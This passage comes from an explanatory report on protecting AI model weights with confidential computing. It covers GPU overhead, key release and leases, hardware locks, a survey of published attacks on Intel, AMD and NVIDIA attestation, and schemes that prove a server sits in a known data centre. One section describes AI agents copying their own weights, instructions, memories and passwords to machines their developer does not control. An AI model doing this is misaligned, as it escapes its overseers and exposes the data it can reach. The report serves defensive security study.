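The range is wide because the GPU calculates at almost full speed and loses time mainly in communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. These delays add up when software sends nearly two hundred small pieces for each step of text. In an artificial test, a step took 2.41 times as long with protection when the software sent the pieces separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them.

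Yin and Wang attributed more of the slowdown to copying. AI software normally saves time by copying data while the GPU calculates, but in confidential mode the copies queue up and delay the program. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in their main test. Both teams also found that moving the waiting to a separate thread helped.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs also adds a delay that software can't remove. This explains why MiniMax-M2.7 slowed less on four GPUs than on eight. It also explains why short answers slowed more, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the input, and that delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. An agent that writes many brief tool calls may therefore slow more than a chatbot that writes long replies. Training is also slower. With a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, each training step took 13% longer,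 and 24% longer in a lower-precision format.

The relative loss may be larger on faster chips. With the same model and software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300, because the B300 finishes its calculations sooner but still waits for the copies. Their B300 figures come from single runs. In each of two sessions, Asad and Grunseid repeated their main eight-GPU test five times with and without protection, and they measured losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

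The Frankfurt bank couldn't rely on the 3% figure, because its model spans two servers and neither study measured traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a network card and GPU memory, so the data has to pass through the processors of both servers over the slow encrypted path.

### The links between GPUs

Large models also depend on the switches that connect the GPUs inside a server. On the B300 machine, a program called Fabric Manager divides the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and sets the routing tables, which determine where data can travel. The cloud company runs this program outside the customer's protected area.

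Yin and Wang found that a customer can check the processor, the GPUs and the apparent health of the links, but not the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables. The GPU groups worked as intended in their tests. When two customers had two GPUs each, each customer could see only its own pair. But a customer can't verify this independently and has to trust the cloud company, which the system is meant to make unnecessary.

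The traffic between the GPUs is encrypted, which should limit what leaks if it is misrouted, though Yin and Wang did not test this. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own protected virtual machine and signing the routing tables. The problem would affect the Frankfurt bank, which has eight linked GPUs in each server, but not a customer with a single GPU.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Suppose a thief breaks into the cloud storage in Frankfurt and downloads the encrypted weights. The file is useless without the data key, which the key service will not release to the thief's machine. The thief could still keep the file and wait for somebody to break the encryption or the key service, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic count even this theft as a risk.

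Encryption cannot restrict access to open-weight models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 mentioned earlier, because their developers have already published the weights. If the bank used such a model, it could encrypt its own copy, but anyone could still download another.

A developer's private model also exists in readable form before encryption, because developers normally train models outside a protected area. A thief who found a forgotten backup from that stage could use it as easily as the original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a protected area from the start. The second option would add the overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured for training.

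People with authority over the keys are another weak point. Anyone allowed to edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the model, even if the current policy has no flaws. The white paper also warns that if the developer retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the approved list, the flawed loader can still obtain the key. A complete log of key releases would help the developer notice misuse, though perhaps only after the weights had been stolen.

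Forough and colleagues stress that tools and external storage remain outside the protected area. An agent can therefore send payment records to the wrong address even if the model's weights never leave the GPUs.

### Taking the key back

If the developer learns that one of the Frankfurt servers is compromised, it can remove the server from the approved list. The server will get no more keys, but the weights already in its GPU memory will stay there and the agent will keep running.

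One way to deal with this is a key lease, in which the loader receives the key for a fixed period and its code erases the key and the weights unless the key service renews the lease. The developer can rely on the erasure because a loader with different code would have failed attestation. The loader also needs a clock that the cloud company can't slow down, which many TEEs lack.

The length of the lease is a tradeoff between security and reliability. With a one-hour lease, a compromised server would lose the model within an hour, but so would every healthy server if the key service were down for more than an hour. A one-day lease would keep the bank's servers running through most outages, but would give an intruder up to a day with the model. The developer could add a backup key service, but that would create a second place from which someone might steal the keys.

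For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This reduces opportunities for misuse but works poorly with short leases. If staff connect the service by hand, a server that crashes at night may have to wait until morning to reload the weights.

Routine maintenance can also cause an outage if a firmware update changes a server's measurements and nobody updates the policy. Spectro Cloud's part in the joint product is to keep the GPU servers in the state that attestation requires.

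After any interruption, the server has to load the model again over the slow path to the GPU. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gibibyte file, with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for confidential GPUs. At the slower speed, a short lease that forced frequent reloading would be a serious nuisance.

### Models that fit only one kind of chip

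Researchers have also tried to make the weights themselves depend on the hardware, so that a copy works badly or not at all elsewhere. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of ways to do this.

Their "soft" locks rely on differences in what chips do efficiently. Some chips, for instance, speed up models in which many of the weights are zero, so the researchers trained models to work well with one proportion of zeros and badly with another. One small image classifier got 93% of its answers right in the approved form and about 10%, no better than guessing, in the other. The lock was not very strong. In some cases, about five rounds of further training recovered most of the accuracy. An unapproved chip could also imitate the approved one in software, although a 2.7-billion-parameter language model then ran at roughly half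 speed.

The "hard" locks scramble the weights with a key derived from the chip's behaviour. One version counts how many clock cycles a chip takes to do a series of additions. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys, which is very few by cryptographic standards. Two different NVIDIA cards also gave the same count, so this version can identify a type of chip but can't distinguish the bank's sixteen chips from others of that type. A better source for the key is the random pattern in which some memory cells start up, which can differ between chips.

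Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own and that a knowledgeable attacker could bypass them. They tested the locks on small models and meant them to be used alongside ordinary encryption.

*LLA* (2025) proposes building the lock into the AI chip. The developer rearranges parts of the model according to a secret key, and small added circuits on the chip undo the rearrangement as the model runs. With the wrong key, the model's performance drops sharply. The design needs chips with these circuits, so it could not protect a model on the GPUs the Frankfurt bank rents today.

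The most extreme version builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's transistors, so there is no weight file to steal. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips of this kind from the company Taalas, each built for one model. They produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU. The model cannot leave its chip, but somebody can carry the chip to another country, where it will run just as well.

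### Could an agent copy itself elsewhere?

Encrypting a model's weights is sometimes proposed as a way to stop an agent from copying itself to machines its developer does not control. How well this works depends mainly on whether the weights are public.

Self-copying has become a more realistic worry. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on it as conflicting, but covers studies only up to August 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has since shown in a test environment that agents with open weights can copy themselves to other machines, while models available only through an API could not copy their own weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, 2026) estimates that small models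 may be months away from doing this on cheap household devices.

Encryption is a real obstacle for a private model like the one in Frankfurt, because the stored weights are useless to anyone without the key, including an agent. The obstacle is stronger if the agent's tools run outside the area that holds the decrypted weights, because code written by the agent then cannot read them. The agent must also be unable to change the key policy or the loader, which may be harder to guarantee as developers hand more of their own engineering to AI agents.

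Encryption offers almost no protection for open models, since anyone, including an agent, can already get the weights. The small models that worry Zhou and Freeman are also the least likely to need a rack of approved GPUs.

Besides its model's weights, an agent has instructions, stored memories and perhaps passwords. Even if the weights are private, the agent could send the rest to another machine and have a different model carry on the work. The Frankfurt developer might not count that as a copy of its model, but an unapproved agent would still have access to the bank's payment records.

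## Published failures of hardware attestation

Attestation and key release depend on hardware that works as its maker intends and on signing keys that never leave the chips. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, academic researchers published at least twelve attacks that broke one or both of these assumptions. Some require the attacker to open the server and attach a device, while others require only control of the server's software, which the Frankfurt bank's cloud company already has.

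### Attacks that need physical access

Four of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but someone with an interposer can still record or interfere with the encrypted traffic. DDR4 is an older kind of server memory, and DDR5 is its successor.

| Attack | Researchers | Products | Equipment | Loss | Vendor response |
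|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Key that signs attestation reports | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Contents of protected memory | AMD considers it out of scope and plans no fix |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; through them, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Under $1,000 | Encryption keys and attestation keys | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
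| DDRop, September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $200 | Integrity of protected memory; on TDX, also its contents and honest attestation | Intel and AMD coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

WireTap exploited the fact that Intel's memory encryption turns the same data into the same scrambled text every time, which lets an observer recognise repeats without the key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the device could be made from second-hand electronics. The researchers took the signing key "from a machine in fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), so a verifier that followed all of Intel's rules would have had no reason to reject that machine.

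Battering RAM came less than a year after BadRAM, an attack on AMD's protection that used $10 of equipment. SecurityWeek reported that the new attack got past the defences in current Intel and AMD cloud processors. It also reported that neither company seemed concerned, because the attacker needs physical access. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, said that the promise to shield data even from the cloud provider "doesn't fully hold up in practice".

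According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both of these attacks on SGX were specific to one generation of its server processors, which used DDR4. The TEE.fail attack extended the method to DDR5 and to Intel's next three generations. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers carried out TEE.fail for under $1,000, and that some of the attestation keys they extracted came from fully updated machines. The attack also worked against AMD's ciphertext hiding, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory.

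TEE.fail matters most to AI because of its effect on GPUs. The researchers used keys from the processors to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing. They could run AI workloads with no protected area and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A genuine GPU report doesn't show that a protected machine is using the GPU unless the verifier can also trust the processor's report. In Frankfurt, two forged processor reports could therefore make sixteen genuine GPU reports useless as evidence that the workload is protected.

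*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different gap. Memory encryption on these processors hides data but has no equivalent of a nonce to prove that the data is current. The researchers compare it to a locked notebook with no dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing. The DDRop board drops some updates to memory, and the processor continues with the old contents.

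On Intel TDX, the researchers used this technique to read a victim's virtual machine. They also made a backdoored virtual machine produce a valid attestation report containing an approved machine's measurement. Intel's stronger memory integrity mode would prevent the first result but not the second. The attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server to install the board and can do everything else through software.

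### Attacks that need only the host's software

AMD's published threat model treats the hypervisor as hostile. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) lists what the customer must trust: the hardware, its microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor), the firmware of AMD's security processor, and the customer's own virtual machine. The threat model also treats the firmware that starts the rest of the server as untrusted, because the motherboard maker or the cloud company controls it. The attacks below stay within this threat model. Zen 3, 4 and 5 are successive generations of AMD processors.

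| Attack | Researchers | Processors | Access | Loss | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | ETH Zurich | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Secrets and integrity of virtual machines | Medium severity; firmware updates |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | CISPA, Germany | Zen 1 to 5 | Privileged control of the host | Control of programs inside a virtual machine; a private key | Updates from mid-2025 |
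| Fabricked, April 2026 | ETH Zurich | Zen 5, with fixes for Zen 3 and 4 too | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Reading and changing memory; forged reports | Fixes in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST, May 2026 | ETH Zurich | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Forged reports; debugging enabled | Fixes in November and December 2025 |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | Full control of the host and its stored firmware | Root secret behind the signing keys | MilanLaunchy fixed in 2021; no action on BadFuse |
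| Staleus, June 2026 | ETH Zurich | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Reading and changing memory | Medium severity; fixes in November and December 2025 |
| Mior, November 2026 | ETH Zurich | Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Reading and changing memory; forged reports | Security firmware in August 2026; full update due in December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | ETH Zurich, Google | EPYC servers | Hypervisor | Saved processor state; a disk-encryption key | Microcode in August 2026; full update due in November |

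SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each part of memory, and the hardware uses it to keep the hypervisor out. The table also protects itself, but only after the security processor has finished creating it. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a hostile host could corrupt the table before then, on every AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP. The researchers said they could extract all of a virtual machine's secrets with a 100% success rate, yet The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of only 5.9 out of 10. The scoring system gives a lower score to attacks that need administrator access, which makes sense for most software but not for confidential computing, which customers buy to protect themselves from administrators.

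The StackWarp attack gave the host control over what programs did inside the virtual machine. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers used it to reconstruct a private key and get past password checks in demonstrations. It considered real attacks unlikely, but said rogue employees at a cloud company or sophisticated intruders could carry them out. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* dates the updates for one line of processors to June and July 2025, about six months before the attack became public. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, trace the problem to a feature that lets one processor core handle two streams of work at once, and conclude that leaving the feature on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity.

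Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all interfere with the interconnect, the wiring that carries data between parts of the chip. AMD lets untrusted start-up firmware configure part of the interconnect and relies on the security processor to catch bad configurations. Schlüter and colleagues found one that the processor missed. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked worked every time. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) report that *BreakFAST* also worked every time, without prior knowledge of the victim's virtual machine.

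The cloud company could forge a report that shows the approved measurement for altered software, which would defeat the check that caught the swapped weights in Frankfurt. The verifier's check that debugging is off would not help either. Schlüter and colleagues enabled debugging on a running virtual machine, and none of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detected it.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a risk of lost updates and corrupted data, and says a practical attack depends on precise timing. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports a 100% success rate and the ability to read and change any memory in a fully attested virtual machine. AMD fixed the flaw, so the disagreement matters mainly to cloud companies that use severity ratings to decide which servers to update first.

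The most recent cases are Mior and Skyfall. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that Mior enabled debugging in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless virtual machine. The Mior team tested only one Zen 5 chip. Skyfall can leak data but can't forge attestation reports. Its researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to make the attack easier, though they say a real attacker could do it without the modification. *SKYFALL* also describes leaks of AMD's decrypted microcode.

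The long list of attacks on AMD processors does not show that Intel's are safer from hostile software. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because Intel had not documented them, whereas AMD publishes some of its code.

### Connections and security chips

An attacker can also target the connection to the protected processor instead of the processor itself. Attestation reports include the connection's key to prevent relay attacks, but this defence now looks weaker than intended. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the traffic to another machine.

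An attacker who has a compromised machine and can redirect traffic to it receives whatever the customer sends. The flaw affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. It is rated high severity, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is adding mathematical checking to its standards for these connections. SC Media attributes the flaw to a protocol that checks a server's software but not its location, and the Frankfurt bank wants to know both.

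AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers flaws in the shared code that manufacturers base their TPMs on, including the TPMs in AMD's firmware. One flaw could let an attacker with elevated privileges on the machine falsify the TPM's attestation keys. AMD recommends a firmware update.

### The dispute over physical access

AMD patched the software attacks because its threat model covers a hostile hypervisor, but it has declined to fix the main physical ones. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gives the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also excludes physical access.

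Proving that every piece of data in memory is current takes extra work. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that Intel and AMD left out this guarantee so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers. Large language models need that much memory.

Critics reply that customers buy the technology as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other possible attackers, including technicians and contractors who work near the racks, people who could tamper with parts during delivery, and governments that could compel a provider to grant access. AMD says it does not offer protection against physical attacks, but customers can easily miss this exclusion and rely on that protection anyway. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, for example, states that "even someone with physical access to the machine sees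 only scrambled data".

AMD did publish the exclusion, so a careful customer could have found it. But the critics are right that it removes much of what most people would understand by protection from the provider. SEV-SNP with current firmware still gives the Frankfurt bank real protection against an intruder who breaks into the cloud company's systems from another country, because that intruder can take over the hypervisor but can't attach a circuit board. It gives the bank much less protection against a technician in the building.

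AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes anyway as an extra layer of defence. In *TDXRay* (2026), a response to research on side channels, AMD says the findings also fall outside the SEV-SNP threat model and advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secret data. That leaves the bank and the model's developer responsible for side-channel leaks of this kind.

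### When the owner is the adversary

The exclusion of physical access matters most when the controls are meant to restrain the hardware's owner. If the Frankfurt bank bought its servers and GPUs, it would have every kind of access in both tables. Its own guards would not stop it from tampering with them, whereas a dishonest technician at a cloud company has to avoid colleagues, cameras and locked doors.

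The $1,000 cost is not much of an obstacle either, since a server with eight GPUs costs many times more. TEE.fail is especially a problem for anyone trying to supervise a hardware owner, because it lets AI workloads run outside the protected area while the attestation still passes. The supervisor would keep receiving valid reports about approved software while the GPUs ran something else.

AMD gives each processor its own signing key, so the owner of a large fleet might have to tamper with many servers, which would give an inspector or an employee more chances to notice. The supervisor can also require firmware that blocks the software attacks. But no update is coming for TEE.fail, so attestation alone can't stop a determined owner from breaking a promise. Some proposals therefore add evidence from outside the processor, such as proof that the machine is in a data centre run by somebody else,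 or a physical fingerprint of the GPU in place of a stored key.

### Updates and new keys

To fix a software flaw, the chipmaker writes new firmware and sends it to server manufacturers, who pass it on to cloud companies. A bank that rents a server then depends on the cloud company to install the update, although that company may be the adversary. AMD addresses this by giving each chip a new signing key with each security version of its firmware, so the bank can tell from the signature whether the server has the update.

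Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how this works. Each chip has a permanent root secret. For each layer of firmware, the chip hashes a secret repeatedly to produce a seed for the current version, and the final seed produces the signing key. In simplified form, for one layer:

seed for version *v* = the root secret, hashed 255 − *v* times

The version 4 seed therefore takes 251 rounds of hashing and the version 5 seed takes 250. Anyone who has the version 5 seed can hash it once to get the version 4 seed, but nobody can run the hash backwards. An attacker who steals a key through a flaw in version 4 therefore can't use it to sign as version 5. Earlier AMD systems used one key for all versions, so a thief who took it from old firmware could forge reports for new firmware too.

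The protection works only if verifiers stop accepting the old version. AMD's notices for BreakFAST (2026) and Fabricked (*SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, 2026) list the minimum versions that a verifier should require for each line of processors. An unpatched server will still pass attestation until the Frankfurt bank raises its minimum. After that, the cloud company has to install the update or the agent loses access to the payment system.

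Updates can take a long time to arrive. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, AMD sent fixes to server manufacturers in November and December, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2026. The same firmware packages also fixed BreakFAST and Staleus on Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. A bank that required the new versions in January would have been safe from all three before the flaws became public, but AMD had not yet issued the notices explaining why the update mattered. Mior, found later in the same interconnect, needed a separate fix. An up-to-date version number shows that a server has the fixes for known flaws, and the record of 2026 suggests that there will be more flaws.

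An update also can't recover what an attacker has already taken. If the cloud company read the agent's passwords in October, the bank has to replace them even if the server is secure by December.

### A leaked root secret

The versioned keys fail if an attacker gets the root secret, because anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from the EPYC 7003, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used one flaw, MilanLaunchy, to run their own code on the security processor, and a second, BadFuse, to get the secret. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version.

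AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first flaw as a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. The company told Shen and Qin that BadFuse needed no action because an attacker has to exploit MilanLaunchy first. This answer is inadequate because AMD's threat model assumes a hostile host, which can reinstall old firmware. AMD created the versioned keys to deal with such rollbacks, but if a chip's root secret has leaked, a report that appears to come from the latest firmware no longer proves anything.

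Shen and Qin suggest hardware changes that would protect future chips. AMD can't replace the flawed start-up code in the EPYC 7003 because it is built into the silicon. A cautious verifier could refuse all reports from that generation, but this would also exclude every honest company that still uses it.

Physical attacks create a similar problem on newer machines. TEE.fail extracted some of its keys from fully updated servers. A firmware update would give such a server a new key, but an attacker whose equipment was still attached could try to extract that one too.

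### Revoking a stolen key

The other remedy is revocation, in which the chipmaker or the verifier adds a key to a list of keys that nobody should trust. This works well once somebody knows which key was stolen, but a thief has good reason to hide the theft, and signatures made with a stolen key look the same as genuine ones.

A signing key stolen from one machine can harm people who have no connection to that machine. Suppose the developer of the Frankfurt model also has customers in other countries, and its key service accepts any up-to-date AMD server that reports the approved loader. A thief buys a server the developer has never heard of, extracts its signing key and signs a report that describes the approved loader. The certificate chain leads back to AMD, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is correct, so the service releases the key to the weights and the developer loses its model.

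The Frankfurt bank's list of approved chips protects it from this, since the thief would need a key from one of the bank's two servers. Services that accept machines from the general public can't easily keep such a list. If they learn that an unknown number of keys have leaked from one kind of processor, they must either trust reports that may be false or turn away all the honest owners of that processor.

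## Showing that a machine stands in a known data centre

A service that can't keep its own list of trusted machines could rely on a data centre operator's list. The operator knows which servers it owns, controls who enters the building, and would lose customers if it were caught tampering with their machines. If it vouches for each server individually, a verifier can reject any chip that isn't on the list, even a genuine one. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a server at home would then fail, because the key can forge reports only for that server, and no honest operator would have listed it.

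The researchers behind WireTap, a physical attack on Intel processors, recommended a step in this direction. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that they used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received its consensus seed, one of the network's central secrets. They advised such networks to require some further permission before admitting a machine.

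### Two reports from one machine

Researchers at two universities and at Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for blockchain trading, designed a scheme called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) and presented it in *Proof of Cloud* (revised March 2026). DCEA requires two reports. One is the usual attestation report on the confidential virtual machine, with a certificate chain leading back to Intel. The other comes from a TPM, with a chain leading back to the cloud company, which certifies only the TPMs in its own data centres.

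Asking for two reports creates an opportunity for fraud. An operator could run the agent on a server in a basement and pair that server's processor report with a TPM report from a respectable data centre. Both signatures would be valid, although no single machine had produced both reports. DCEA is meant to prevent this substitution by linking the reports in four steps:

1. When the physical server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for virtual machines. The physical TPM stores the measurements.
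2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the same public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the nonce and both certificate chains, and confirms that the key named in the processor's report is the one that signed the TPM's report.

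The TPM's certificate and a unique hardware number in Intel's report identify the machine. The verifier also compares the software measurements in the two reports, but a match can't identify a machine because two servers with the same software give the same values.

The full chain applies when a customer rents a whole physical server and installs its own hypervisor. The verifier then needs to know which hypervisors to approve, so the researchers want the hypervisor and firmware to be open source. In an ordinary cloud service, the cloud company runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate. The link between the reports then depends more on the company's honesty than on hardware, and the researchers acknowledge that this is weaker.

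### What DCEA assumes and how long it takes

DCEA does not detect a circuit board placed between a processor and its memory. The verifier learns only which company is responsible for keeping such devices out. DCEA assumes that this company does not tamper with its own hardware and issues correct certificates. It also assumes that the processor and TPM are genuine, that nobody compromised the server before it reached the data centre, and that somebody erases its sensitive keys when the server leaves.

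The cloud company's software, by contrast, may be hostile. The researchers formally prove that, under their assumptions, an attacker who controls the host's software can't pass off evidence from two machines as evidence from one. If the TPM link fails anyway, the customer still has the ordinary protection of a TEE.

The checks are fast enough for most uses. Over 500 runs, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a report. On Google's cloud, Intel's attestation took 0.05 seconds and comparing the measurements took about 0.2, so the researchers put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds, and Intel's attestation took 1.1 seconds on a local server. The stronger version therefore takes nearly two seconds if the steps run one after another, though a server can prepare both reports at the same time. Either delay would be negligible for an agent that attests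 once at the start of a long task.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies the researchers compared, only Google fully supported both versions of DCEA.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. It is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft by three Intel engineers, defines its contents as the machine's identity number, the owner's name (preferably an internet domain name), and the statement's start and expiry dates. The same identity number appears in the machine's attestation evidence, so the verifier only has to check that the two match, and a dishonest operator has no separate TPM report to swap.

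The owner or a company acting for the owner, not Intel, signs these endorsements, and each verifier has to decide whose signatures to accept. Anyone could sign a statement that a server in a basement belongs to a famous cloud company, and a verifier that didn't check the signer would accept it.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a blog post that compares POE with DCEA, explains that a machine's identity number is separate from its processor's permanent number. The machine generates the identity number when it first starts, and Intel signs a manifest that connects the two. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity number, which makes any old endorsement useless, so an owner should reset a server before selling it.

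POE does not check the hypervisor, so a dishonest employee of the cloud company could run a modified one on a properly endorsed server and use it to spy on customers through side channels. *Proof of Cloud* suggests using POE to identify the machines in a fleet and DCEA to check the host's software.

POE is still new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for creating endorsements. That version could only extract identity numbers from machines. Bronk and colleagues say the tool can also sign endorsements, and they list a second tool that checks them.

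### Google's public registry

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how to check the location of a virtual machine that uses Intel TDX. The certificate behind each attestation report contains a number that identifies the physical host. A verifier can look up this number in a public registry, which gives the host's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The location in Google's example is "us-central1", which is a cloud region, not a particular building.

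Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number into the attestation report. This stops anyone from substituting a report from another customer's virtual machine. The report's signature can be traced to Intel, but it doesn't prove that the zone is correct, because Google supplies the zone. The guide describes no signature on the registry record, so the verifier has to rely on the record having come from Google's storage.

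Flashbots added Google's check to its attestation software in 2026. The check lets a customer of a Flashbots service tell a Google data centre from "potentially someone's basement". Flashbots would have preferred POE, which any hosting company could adopt, but Google's check was ready to use.

### The Proof of Cloud alliance

A group of companies that run protected servers responded to TEE.fail by forming the Proof of Cloud alliance. The alliance has the same name as the paper but maintains a different system. Secret Network, a founding member, said that members would check that each other's servers were in data centres that prevent physical access.

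iExec, another member, describes the inspections on a page that is also called *Proof of Cloud*. Members confirm that a machine is in a professional data centre, then record its hardware number and location in a public register, and several members have to approve the entry. The register started small. zkVerify (2025) reported in December on an early round of inspections that covered five machines, with a sixth to follow.

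To check a machine, a customer sends its attestation report to one of the alliance's servers. According to the Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the server verifies the report, extracts the chip's number and checks it against lists of approved and revoked machines. If the machine passes, the server returns a signed token that contains the chip's number, a label, the time and the software measurements. The customer still has to decide whether that software is acceptable. An optional mode requires signatures from several members.

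Unlike the other schemes, the register has someone from outside the operating company inspect the machine. But the inspectors work for companies that run such servers themselves and benefit when customers trust them, so an independent auditor would be more convincing. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's rules also seem unsettled, since its *Proof of Cloud Website* lists the charter as a draft, version 0.1.

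### When a machine moves or changes hands

| Scheme | Who vouches | What they sign | After a move or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud company | A certificate for the server's TPM | The company should erase sensitive keys when the server leaves its data centre |
| POE | The owner or its delegate | The machine's identity number, the owner's name and the dates | A move changes nothing; after a sale, a factory reset makes the endorsement useless |
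| Google's registry | Google | Nothing on the registry record, as far as Google's guide describes it | Google has to correct the record |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Member companies | A token with the chip's number, a label and the time | Members have to find out and revoke the machine |

Every scheme depends on somebody keeping records up to date. *Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the blog post, describes the evidence as a snapshot. If a dishonest operator removed an endorsed machine from its data centre, the machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its inventory. A stolen machine would also keep passing if the thief restarted it without a factory reset.

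With POE this could go on for years, because Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Their format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. An owner can revoke the certificate that signed it, but this cancels every other endorsement signed with that certificate, so Bronk and colleagues suggest separate certificates for different fleets or batches.

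Phala, another founding member of the alliance, says that its scheme can detect and revoke relocated hardware "immediately", but the server's documentation suggests a slower process. Somebody first has to notice that the machine has gone. Developers then build the list of revoked machines into the software, so a new revocation has no effect on a running server until somebody installs a new version.

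### Ownership and location

Suppose the Frankfurt bank's cloud company moves the two servers to one of its own data centres in another country. Their POE would remain both valid and true, because the owner hasn't changed and the format has no field for a country or building. A POE could help a customer who wants to avoid servers kept in someone's basement, but a bank that has approved only Frankfurt needs different evidence.

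The other schemes can provide some information about location. Google's registry gives a region, and the alliance ties each machine to a place. The certificates of virtual TPMs, which DCEA uses, often include a region and zone too. *Proof of Cloud* treats this as a privacy problem, because a company may not want outsiders to know where its machines are. It suggests a cryptographic proof that a machine belongs to an approved provider, without revealing the other details. That would suit many customers, but not the Frankfurt bank, which needs to know the machine's location.

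The owner's name may not even identify everyone the customer depends on. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that one company may make the hardware, another may run the facility that assembles it, a third may maintain the software that manages it, and intermediaries may sell the service. A verifier that accepts an endorsement from a well-known cloud company may also be relying on companies it doesn't know about.

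### Trusting the cloud company again

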